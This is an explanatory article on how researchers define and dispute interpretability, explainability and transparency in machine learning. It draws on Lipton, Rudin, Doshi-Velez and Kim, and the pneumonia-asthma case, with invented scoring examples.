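# What "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" mean in machine learning, and why researchers disagree

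## What are people calling interpretable, explainable or transparent?

Researchers, companies and lawmakers call machine-learning systems interpretable, explainable or transparent mostly to describe how well people can understand them. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour largely from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and even its makers often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. Research on this problem goes back at least to the early 1990s and covers medical risk scores, image classifiers and, more recently, large language models. The three words have no agreed definitions. Some researchers use them as synonyms, while others distinguish them in different ways, and Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" refers to more than one concept.

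### Models and training

Much of the dispute concerns supervised models, which predict something about a case from its features, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Developers train these models on past cases whose outcomes they already know. For *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Each record had 46 features from the medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

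A model also contains parameters, the numbers that determine how features turn into a prediction. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers to minimize some measure of error on the training cases, called the training objective. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the function they define is the model. The objective usually measures only error, so a model can do well on it, as Lipton points out, by exploiting correlations that have no causal meaning.

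Three kinds of model come up often in the literature. The first is the linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone who knows the weights can work out how much the prediction changes when one feature changes. Logistic regression, a standard tool in medical research, is a linear model with an added step that converts the total into a probability.

A decision tree is a flow chart. The branch taken at each fork depends on the value of one feature, such as whether a patient is 65 or over or has low blood pressure, and the final branch ends in a prediction. Training selects the questions and their order. A tree can have thousands of branches even though each patient passes through only a handful of forks.

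A neural network sends the features through many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. Each step is easy arithmetic, but there are a great many steps. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and uses about 10 billion operations to classify a single image.

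### A small pneumonia score

Suppose a hospital rates each pneumonia patient's risk of dying with the card below. All the numbers are invented.

| Fact about the patient | Points (invented) |
|---|---|
| Age 65 or over | 3 |
| Low blood pressure | 2 |
| Asthma | −1 |

A higher total means a higher risk. A 72-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The same patient without asthma would score 5.

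The card is a linear model. Its features are three yes-or-no facts, coded as 1 or 0, and its parameters are 3, 2 and −1. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a linear model with few terms and whole-number weights a scoring system. Physicians have devised hundreds of them by hand, but an algorithm can also learn one from data. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It has five lines, each of which adds or subtracts one point, and a table that converts the total into a probability, from 11.9% for a total of −1 to 95.3% for a total of 4. To keep the model this short, developers train it to minimize the usual measure of error plus a penalty for every term. With a penalty of 0.01, the algorithm adds a line only if that line cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

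The minus sign on asthma copies a real finding, although asthma hardly protects anyone from pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a large American research project trained several kinds of model on pneumonia records. One was a set of if-then rules, which included the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was genuine because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died than in the general population. But the project's purpose was to predict risk before admission, to decide who could safely stay at home, so the rule was dangerous. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model on one of the project's datasets, and the same pattern appeared.

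### Black boxes, complicated and secret

A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow. Rudin says a model can be one either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because the function is proprietary and its owner keeps it hidden. The PHG Foundation's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) makes nearly the same division, describing the workings as "either unknown to the observer or known but uninterpretable".

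The neural networks in the 1990s pneumonia project were black boxes because of their complexity, even though the researchers could inspect every weight. They were also the project's most accurate models. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC measures how reliably a model ranks the patients who died above those who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients. They knew ways to repair the asthma problem, but they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns, perhaps for pregnant women, that nobody would notice.

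COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It is a black box because its calculation, which uses more than 130 factors, is a trade secret. Rudin concludes from its documentation that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published the calculation.

Publishing a model ends its secrecy but doesn't make a complicated model easier to understand. The pneumonia card would become a black box if a company sold it to hospitals as sealed software, even though the hidden calculation would still involve three small numbers. A company's unpublished neural network is a black box both because it is secret and because it is complicated.

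### What the explanation methods produce

When people cannot read a model directly, researchers often build a separate account of it after training, called a post-hoc explanation. Several methods for producing these explanations come up repeatedly in debates about the three terms.

A saliency map shows which pixels in a single image most influence a network's output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of a given photograph by their influence on an image classifier's score for one class. When each pixel is shaded by its influence, the bright areas usually coincide with the object. A viewer cannot tell from the map what the network does with those pixels.

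A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. LIME, a well-known method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produces a short list of features with weights. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. To find the weights, LIME creates many altered versions of the case, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to those predictions, with the versions nearest the original counting most.

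*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from a base value, the prediction expected before anything is known about the case. SHAP divides the difference between that value and the actual prediction among the features, so that their contributions add up to it exactly. If the average patient at the hospital gets 1.8 points for age and the 72-year-old gets 3, SHAP assigns age 1.2, provided the three features vary independently of one another. The card gives 3 because it measures from zero rather than from the average patient, so both numbers are right.

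A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a black box. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the black box as a teacher and the surrogate as a model such as a decision tree or a sparse linear model. Developers run the black box on many cases, then train the surrogate on its predictions instead of the true outcomes. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) started with a random forest, which estimated diabetes risk by pooling the predictions of many decision trees. Their surrogate was a single tree.

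Surrogate models are older than most of the current vocabulary. According to *Concept Tree* (2019), Craven and Shavlik published a surrogate method, TREPAN, in 1996. The black box still makes the predictions, and the surrogate is used to explain them. Researchers usually test a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases on which the two models agree. LIME's small linear model is also a surrogate, but it stands in for the black box only for inputs close to the case being explained.

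### What the words describe

People apply the three words to at least five kinds of thing: a model, a single prediction, a training procedure, an explanation and an organisation. A claim that is true of one can be false of another, even when they belong to the same system.

People most often apply these words to the model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as mainly a feature of a model's form, regardless of the values its parameters and outputs take. By that standard, the pneumonia card would be just as interpretable with 7 points for age as with 3. Another question is how much of the model a person has to understand. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on the subject, would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very sparse linear models and very short trees, if it applies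 to any model. It notes that a reader can still interpret individual weights in a regression with hundreds of features.

Other writers apply the terms to a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues define "explaining a prediction" as presenting text or images from which a person can understand how the parts of one case relate to the model's output. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper, uses "interpretability" for how a model works internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. A person can understand a prediction without understanding much about the model. *Methods Overview* gives the example of a classifier that labels an image by finding the most similar images in its collection and taking their most common label. Showing those similar images fully explains that one label, but a person who has seen them still knows little about how the classifier would label other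 images.

The training procedure can also be called interpretable. Lipton asks whether interpretability belongs to features, parameters, models or training algorithms. He notes that one can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but that deep neural networks had no such guarantee when he wrote. Someone can understand a model without understanding how it was trained. A doctor can add up the points on the pneumonia card in seconds without knowing whose records the hospital used, who chose 3 points for age, or whether training again would have produced 4.

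An explanation can also be more or less interpretable. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand why it was made, even if they can see every weight. They add that interpretability depends on the audience, since a machine-learning practitioner may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network, while a layperson would prefer a few weighted features. Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness, meaning how accurately it describes the system's operation. A list of ResNet's 50 million parameters and every operation on them would be complete, but nobody could understand the system by reading it.

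Finally, "transparent" can describe an organisation, and this use need not involve understanding any calculation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their products. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. The fall may partly reflect changes to the indicators between the two editions, but the team also found that some companies had disclosed less. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues call transparency "a nebulous concept" and offer the index partly as a way to define it more precisely.

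*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey on the data behind large language models, also uses "transparency" to mean openness, and it defines interpretability and explainability separately. For language models, its definition of transparency requires developers to disclose the parameters and let users observe additions such as filters and calls to outside tools. A company could meet that requirement with a network that no one can understand. The same network would be opaque in Lipton's usage, where transparency means understanding the mechanism by which a model works.

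Researchers disagree about whether the three words name one property, several, or none. If they name one, it should be possible, at least in principle, to place the pneumonia card, a LIME list and a neural network on a common scale. If they name several, a claim that a model is interpretable is incomplete until its author says what is interpretable and in what sense, and a change that helps in one sense may hurt in another. If they name none, the words mainly express approval, and a hospital would do better to ask directly for what it wants, for example that a doctor be able to spot the asthma rule before a patient is sent home.

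## Which goals has "interpretability" been asked to serve?

Lipton first criticized the word in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 article for the data-science site KDnuggets. He questioned the popular belief that logistic regression is interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. He imagined a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of features. Anyone can measure its accuracy, and can measure a neural network's without understanding a single weight. People who know how accurate both models are still call only the first interpretable, so they must mean something other than accuracy. Lipton closed by asking why people want interpretability and what they are willing to sacrifice for it.

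### Two explanations for a missing definition

The *Mythos* paper followed a year later. Lipton observed that researchers kept publishing methods they called interpretable, but few said what the word meant. Either they shared an unwritten definition or the term was ill-defined, in which case claims about interpretability might have a "quasi-scientific character". To find out which, he looked at why researchers wanted interpretability and which properties of a model they thought would provide it. A shared definition should have produced roughly consistent answers, but both the motives and the technical descriptions varied and sometimes conflicted. He concluded that the word covered several distinct ideas.

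The varied motives are weaker evidence that "interpretability" has many meanings than the varied descriptions are. One property can be useful in many ways, just as people want money for many reasons without "money" having many meanings. But researchers also called different properties interpretable, such as a model's small size or a picture of what a network has learned, and that is harder to explain away. The either-or also leaves out a middle case, in which people share a rough sense of the word that works for easy comparisons and fails for hard ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described something like this in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They thought the usual notions were reasonable, since people find them so, but could not see how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.

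Lipton returned to the motives for interpretability in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017). The title quotes an imaginary researcher who says that doctors will not accept a neural network's cancer diagnosis without knowing the reason for it. Lipton thought this unease was well founded but a poor basis for a research field, because few researchers had asked doctors what they wanted or whether any method could supply it. Some demands cannot be met. If borrowers insist that whoever decides on their loan must understand what a loan is, no explanation method can make a model that only learns correlations acceptable to them. Other complaints, such as that neural networks rely on spurious correlations, apply to linear models too.

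Lipton's 2017 paper also showed that whether a decision-maker counts as interpretable depends heavily on which sense of the word is used. A linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple. It can perhaps give verbal reasons if somebody adds a post-hoc method, but it certainly cannot explain how the world produces the patterns it relies on. Lipton wrote that the answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker. Nobody can trace the calculation in a doctor's brain, but a doctor can explain a decision by describing how a disease works.

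### The five goals

Many researchers want interpretability so that people can trust a model, and Lipton found that "trust" might mean several things. It might be confidence that the model predicts well, in which case a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust even if nobody can understand it. It might be a feeling of ease with a model one understands, whether or not the understanding serves any purpose. It might also be confidence that the model will do well at what people care about. For example, a model that police use to decide where to send officers may forecast crime accurately without accounting for racial bias in its training data, or for the way its forecasts send even more officers to over-policed neighbourhoods.

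Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. A model that errs only where people also err can take over from them without adding errors, whereas one that fails on cases people find easy needs a supervisor. A hospital could check this by comparing the model's errors with those of doctors on the same patients, without looking inside the model. So at least two things people call trust, good prediction and safe delegation, don't strictly require interpretability.

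Researchers also hope to learn about causes. A regression may reveal a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, and scientists can then test whether the drug causes them. The association alone doesn't establish this, because an unobserved factor may cause both. Individual weights can also be misleading. In the diabetes model from 2015, one would expect exercise to have a negative weight. But if the data include blood glucose, a much better predictor, training shifts weight to glucose, and the weight on exercise may no longer reflect the effect of exercise.

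Transferability is a model's ability to keep working in conditions that differ from its training data. Developers usually split one collection of cases at random into a training set and a test set, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Real conditions change over time, sometimes because of the model's own predictions. Some people also try to fool the model, for instance by altering an image so slightly that no human would notice but a neural network misclassifies it.

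Informativeness matters when a model advises a person who makes the decision. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser could just name a conference, but the student could do more with the reasons. Similarly, a diagnostic model might show a doctor past cases that resemble the patient's, which can help the doctor even if it doesn't explain how the model works.

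The last goal is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and a good AUC gives little assurance that those predictions don't discriminate by race. European law gave researchers a further motive with its much-debated "right to explanation". Lipton noted that the same rules suggested that people should be able to contest a decision. To make that possible, an explanation would have to make claims that someone could show to be false, and there would have to be a way to change the decision if someone did. He found little published work on interpretability that addressed this.

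### The asthma pattern, before and after

Lipton's main example of transferability is the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as lower risk because hospitals had treated them intensively. The case is also relevant to most of the other goals he discusses.

In the 1990s project, the logistic regression wrongly learned, as the rule-based model had, that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death, and the researchers assumed that the neural networks had too. The error was easier to find and fix in the logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma from negative to zero or a positive number. For the networks, Caruana and colleagues list several possible repairs: retraining without asthmatic patients, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling the asthmatic patients as if they had died. None of these would have caught other patterns that the researchers worried they had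 missed, so they went ahead with logistic regression.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. Each feature has its own graph, which shows how much each value adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk, and a few pairs of features share a heat map. As in logistic regression, the model converts the sum of these contributions into a probability. The pneumonia version had 56 such terms. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so in this case the researchers did not lose accuracy by using a model they could read.

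In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and said they would edit or remove both terms if further investigation confirmed it. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Apparently, staff considered any rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute normal and did not enter it.

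Caruana and colleagues could see from the model where to look for a problem, but not what the correct risk was. An expert can redraw the asthma graph so that it raises the risk, but the records don't show how often asthmatic patients die at home, and no hospital could ethically withhold treatment to find out. The researchers also warned against reading the other graphs causally. For example, risk jumped at about age 67, perhaps because patients had retired and their insurance or activity had changed, or perhaps because of a quirk in the fitting. Some graphs would also change if the model were retrained with features added or removed.

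Whether the asthma term needs repair depends on how the model is used. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model good for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive, and asthmatic patients do die less often under that care.

### What the training objective leaves out

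The usual way to score a model requires only its predictions and the true outcomes. Lipton reasoned that if people who already have that score still ask for an interpretation, they must want something the score leaves out. The demand for interpretability arises when the formal objective doesn't match the real consequences of using the model. A company that hires by algorithm wants productive employees, but also wants to act ethically and legally, and nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. In the 2018 version of the paper, Lipton added that if developers could write such a function, they might include it in the training objective and consider the problem solved.

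Doshi-Velez and Kim reached a similar view without relying on a list of goals. They argued that the need for interpretability arises because people have not fully formalized the problem, so they cannot optimize or evaluate everything that matters. They distinguished this incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be and take that into account. When the problem is incompletely formalized, they cannot calculate the error this way because its source is missing from the formulation.

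The −1 for asthma on the pneumonia card shows the difference. It might be uncertain because the hospital had records for only a few asthmatic patients, and more records would fix that. But if the new records came from hospitals that also sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, they would only make the hospital more confident in the −1, however many there were. They would still contain no information about asthmatic patients who stayed at home.

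Doshi-Velez and Kim give examples of incompleteness from several areas:

- In science, people want knowledge and cannot fully state in advance what would count as knowledge.
- In safety, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail.
- In ethics, a notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or a bias may be one that nobody thought of.
- A system may optimize a stand-in for the real goal, such as cholesterol levels without regard to whether patients will keep taking the drug.
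- Two goals may compete, such as privacy and accurate prediction, without anyone knowing exactly how much of one costs how much of the other.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's account is more testable than Lipton's in one respect, because it also predicts when people won't need explanations. They say explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied and tested the problem so well in practice that they trust the system despite its imperfections. Their examples are advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. It would count against the account if engineers of a thoroughly validated collision-avoidance system still had good reason to demand an explanation of how it works.

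Incompleteness may explain why people ask for explanations, but it is less convincing as an account of when explanations help, because an explanation can miss the gap. If the card had left out asthma, nobody reading it would have seen a suspicious number. Competing goals are an even harder case. A hospital that knows exactly how much accuracy it loses for each gain in privacy still has to decide how much to give up, and understanding the model better won't settle that. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible.

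### One card, several verdicts

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, distinguish two ways in which any such goal can be satisfied. It is substantially satisfied when the system has the desired property, such as fairness, and epistemically satisfied when the people concerned can find out whether, and how far, the system has it. The table below applies both criteria to the card, assuming that it ranked past patients well and that the hospital wants to use it to decide whom to admit.

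| Goal | Does the card achieve it? | Can a doctor tell by reading it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, as good prediction | Yes, for past patients | No, only by testing it on records |
| Trust, as willingness to hand over the decision | No, it underrates asthmatic patients, whom a doctor would admit | Yes, if the minus sign looks wrong |
| Causality | No, asthma does not protect anyone | Only with knowledge of how hospitals treated asthma |
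| Transferability | No, patients at home get no intensive care | Same as for causality |
| Informativeness | Yes, it shows what raised or lowered a score | Yes |
| Fairness | Unknown | In part: race is not on the card, but the errors may still fall mostly on one group |

It is correct to call the card interpretable because it has three whole numbers, and also correct to say that it explains nothing about pneumonia. The second column also shows that an interpretable model can still be a bad one, since the card is easy to read but would send asthmatic patients home. Its simplicity helps because a doctor who already knows something about asthma can see the minus sign and object. Doctors would have no such background knowledge to help them with a feature nobody understood.

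### Do the goals conflict?

Lipton called the motives for interpretability "diverse and occasionally discordant", and the evidence supports that wording. He did not make the stronger claim that no model could serve all the goals.

In the pneumonia case, the same explanation served both causality and transferability. A doctor who asks why asthma lowers the score, and remembers that patients with asthma received intensive care, can correct a false belief about the disease and see that the card will fail for patients who have not yet reached hospital. The two goals are compatible but distinct, because an insurer needs the model to work for next year's patients and does not need to know the cause.

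Explaining decisions to the people they affect, which is part of fairness as Lipton describes it, can conflict with transferability. The credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, citing interpretability as a reason. Borrowers who know which features count can improve them without becoming better at repaying. For example, they can lower their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and keeping their spending the same. FICO and the credit bureau Experian have published guides to raising one's score. Lipton warned that if enough people do this, the score may stop predicting repayment. Langer and colleagues give a similar example from recruitment, where a candidate who learns the reason for a low test score may be able to game the test, making it useless.

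The conflict arises only for features that people can change without changing what those features are supposed to indicate. If a lender tells someone that late payments lowered their score and they start paying on time, the lender has lost nothing. A lender could also explain the model only to a regulator, which would prevent gaming but leave rejected applicants with little basis for contesting the decision.

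Goals that later writers added behave similarly. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) reports that fairness and privacy often reinforce each other, but can conflict when protecting privacy reduces accuracy more for sensitive groups than for others. It traces such trade-offs to what each goal requires to stay constant, and says they become unavoidable when two goals demand stability under different changes and those demands conflict. Explanations meant to increase trust can also damage privacy directly. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes research which found that surrogate models used as explanations can expose sensitive training data to attackers.

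Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, had already attributed the disagreement over the word to the different communities that use it. They judged these communities' concerns "broadly compatible" but not identical. The credit example fits that description. Most of what a lender, a regulator and a borrower want from a scoring model can coexist, except the borrower's wish to see exactly how to raise the score.

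### Longer lists

Later surveys added more goals. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, covered about 400 publications and sorted many of them under nine goals. They reported that almost none of the papers fully agreed on what an explainable model should achieve. The numbers below are counts of the papers they list under each goal, and one paper can appear under several.

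| Goal | Papers |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | 111 |
| Transferability | 50 |
| Accessibility (non-experts can help improve the model) | 31 |
| Confidence (the model is stable and reliable) | 15 |
| Fairness | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | 9 |
| Interactivity (users can adjust the model) | 8 |
| Causality | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | 1 |

The counts are less informative than they look because the labels have changed meaning. Lipton used "informativeness" to mean giving useful information to a person making a decision. As Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it, the goal in most of the 111 papers was information about the model's inner relations. The meaning of "transferability" also changed, from holding up under new conditions to understanding a model well enough to reuse or improve it. Lipton's paper is listed under five of the nine goals but not under causality, although causality is one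 of his headings.

Two years later, Langer and colleagues found 29 goals in more than 100 publications, among them acceptance, legal compliance, safety and ease of debugging. One of the 29 is transparency, which other authors treat as a way of getting explanations rather than a reason for wanting them. Langer and colleagues acknowledged that authors probably use the same term for different goals and different terms for the same goal. They list 78 papers under trust, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues listed 9 under trustworthiness. Part of this difference must come from which papers each team collected. Langer and colleagues looked for papers that argued for explanations, and such papers tend to mention trust, whereas the earlier survey covered many papers that only introduced a method.

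In *Interpretable Deep Learning*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) grouped 14 goals that earlier authors had proposed according to what each applies to. Plausibility concerns whether a person can understand an explanation, while faithfulness applies to the method that produces the explanation. Fairness and privacy are constraints on the model, and accountability concerns the system as a whole. This grouping is useful because it shows that a single list had mixed requirements for quite different things, although transparency still appeared in two of the groups.

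Sorting goals by audience has been more popular. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems, contrasts a data scientist who wants an accurate model, a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model is fair, and an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused a loan. An explanation that satisfies one of them may be useless to another. Sorting by audience is more practical than asking whether the model is interpretable, because a developer can ask the regulator or the applicant whether the explanation worked.

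Langer and colleagues identified 78 papers that linked explanations to trust, but 67 of them contained no empirical test of the link. Of the other 11, two reported evidence of an effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

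## What would it take for a person to understand a whole model?

In the *Mythos* paper, Lipton describes three levels of transparency, by which he means understanding a model's mechanism. A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it at once. It is decomposable if each of its parts makes sense. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the procedure that trained it. A model can do well at one level and badly at another.

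### Carrying out the calculation

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The pneumonia card is simulatable because a doctor adds at most three numbers. This definition also fits the common claim that sparse linear models, in which most weights are zero, are more interpretable than dense ones.

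The table below applies it to three other models. The decision tree is full, so every path from top to bottom has 20 yes-or-no questions. The neural network has three inputs, two hidden units (the intermediate sums between input and output) and one output.

| Model | Size of the whole model | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1,000 non-zero weights | 1,000 multiplications, then a sum |
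| Decision tree | 1,048,575 questions, 1,048,576 leaves | 20 comparisons |
| Neural network | 11 parameters | 8 multiplications and a few additions |

The number of questions in the tree doubles at each level, so 20 levels produce about a million leaves. In the network, each hidden unit has three weights and a constant, and the output has two weights and a constant, for a total of 11 parameters. Eight of them are weights, and each prediction uses every weight once.

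Because a tree can grow much faster than the path through it, Lipton suggested that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a prediction. The linear model is simpler by the first measure and the tree by the second. At ten seconds a step, a person would need almost three hours to do the linear model's multiplications for one prediction, and about as long to read the whole model. The tree's comparisons for one prediction would take just over three minutes, but reading every question in the tree would take four months without sleep.

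A doctor can check one patient's prediction by reading only that patient's path through the tree, but looking for another mistake like the asthma rule requires reading the whole tree. The bottom row alone has 524,288 questions, and asthma could lower the predicted risk at some of them and raise it at others.

Lipton conceded that what counts as a "reasonable" time for working through a model is subjective, but thought that the limits of human cognition restrict the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. That range is narrow enough to rule out reading a decision tree with a million leaves, but too wide to settle whether a linear model becomes too long at 30 weights or at 300.

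The neural network is small enough to work through here. Suppose a hospital trains it on the card's three facts, coded as 1 or 0, and gets these invented parameters:

- Unit A = 2 × age + 1 × low blood pressure − 1 × asthma − 1
- Unit B = 1 × age − 2 × low blood pressure + 3 × asthma − 1
- Score = 4 × A − 1 × B + 1

If A or B is negative, the network replaces it with 0. For the 72-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma, A is 1, B is 1 and the score is 4, the same as on the card. The three facts have only eight combinations, so anyone could write out everything the network does in eight lines. The network is simulatable in both senses, but no doctor could say what unit B measures.

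### Understanding the parts

In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A question in a decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might describe how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome. Lipton pointed out that the inputs themselves must be understandable, which excludes even some very small models, such as a linear model with three weights on anonymized features.

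A weight may also depend on which other features the model has, as the weight on exercise does in Lipton's diabetes model. In another of his examples, the association between vaccination and flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The invented data below show how this can happen.

| Group | Vaccinated who caught flu | Unvaccinated who caught flu |
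|---|---|---|
| 200 elderly people | 36 of 180 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 200 young people | 1 of 20 (5%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| Everyone | 37 of 200 (18.5%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |

A linear model whose only feature is vaccination starts from a flu risk of 13% and gives vaccination a weight of +5.5 percentage points. If the developer adds a feature for being elderly and retrains the model on the same people, again by least squares, the weight on vaccination becomes −12.5 points. The sign changes because 180 of the 200 vaccinated people were elderly, and elderly people caught flu more often whether or not they had the vaccine.

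Both weights are correct, but both can be misread. The +5.5 reflects the higher rate of flu among vaccinated people in these data, and a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the vaccine causes flu. The −12.5 is a compromise between two groups, because the model has only one weight for vaccination. Vaccinated people had a risk 20 points lower among the elderly and 5 points lower among the young.

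So nobody can explain a weight properly without knowing which other features the model contains. This makes decomposability, the idea that a person can understand a model one part at a time, harder to achieve than it looks. The −1 on the pneumonia card has the same problem, since the card leaves out intensive care.

### Understanding the training

Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that chose the parameters. For linear models, Lipton wrote, researchers understand the shape of the error surface, which gives the error for every possible setting of the weights. With one weight and least squares, the surface is a U-shaped curve, and for the vaccination-only model its lowest point is at +5.5. With more weights, it is a bowl. Researchers can therefore prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, as long as no feature duplicates others. If a developer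 entered age in both years and months, for example, training could divide the weight between them in endless ways. The guarantee is useful when software retrains a model on new records without supervision.

Deep networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. The best parameters for the hospital's small network can't be unique, because swapping units A and B, along with their weights in the score, changes the parameters but leaves every patient's score the same. That swap is harmless, but training the same network twice from different starting points can also produce models that disagree about patients, which is a more serious problem.

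Decision trees are easy to follow, but people may understand less about how they were trained. Since the 1980s, most programs have built trees greedily, choosing the best question for the top, then the best question for each branch, without revising earlier choices. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, compared two trees for a classic test dataset. The greedy algorithm CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that got 69.4% of the test cases right. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that finds the best possible balance between accuracy and size on the training data, produced one with 9 leaves that got 73.2% right. A person could simulate the CART tree without knowing that a smaller, more accurate one existed.

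### Are linear models more interpretable than neural networks?

Many researchers have treated interpretability as a property of the type of model. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) cites a 2007 paper by Kotsiantis that describes decision trees and rule learners as naturally easy to interpret and neural networks as very hard to interpret. It contrasts this with Lipton's view that no linear model, rule-based system or decision tree is intrinsically interpretable. A long enough list of rules or weights could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

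Lipton concluded that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks, because the comparison depends on the notion of interpretability. Linear models are clearly more algorithmically transparent, but they lose simulatability when they have too many features, and decomposability when developers have engineered the features heavily. Lipton thought that developers often have to choose between a network that works on raw or lightly processed data that people recognise and a linear model that may need elaborate hand-made features to predict as well. In his own work on clinical records over time, linear models came close to the accuracy of neural networks only by losing decomposability.

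The argument is correct, but its comparison of a huge linear model with a tiny network is lopsided. Given the same inputs, a linear model is smaller than any ordinary network that uses all of them. With three inputs, for example, a linear model has 4 parameters (three weights and a constant), while the hospital's network has 11. The linear model can be larger only if it needs more inputs than the network to predict equally well. Lipton's clinical example suggests that this happens with measurements over time. It is less common for tables of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure, where, according to Rudin, simple and complex models often predict about equally well after some preparation of the data. For such tables, the popular belief about linear models is mostly right.

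In his trade-off, Lipton also gives networks too much credit for decomposability. He bases it on people being able to understand their inputs, but his definition covers parameters and calculations as well. The inputs to the hospital's network are as clear as the card's, but unit B has no medical meaning.

### Interpretability as a restriction on the model

Rudin started from how developers build a model. In her definition, an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the subject. She named several kinds of constraint, including these:

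- Sparsity limits the number of features or terms. The pneumonia card has three.
- Monotonicity lets the prediction move in only one direction as a feature increases. If developers had required that asthma never lower the risk, training would have given it 0 points instead of −1.
- Additivity makes each feature contribute separately, so that the model only adds up the contributions.

Rudin and her colleagues later extended the recipe for scoring systems, error plus a penalty for every term, to other kinds of penalty. Developers look for the model that minimizes

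average error on the training cases + C × interpretability penalty,

and they may also rule out some models altogether. The number C determines how much accuracy they will give up for a lower penalty. For the nine-leaf tree, the penalty was the number of leaves.

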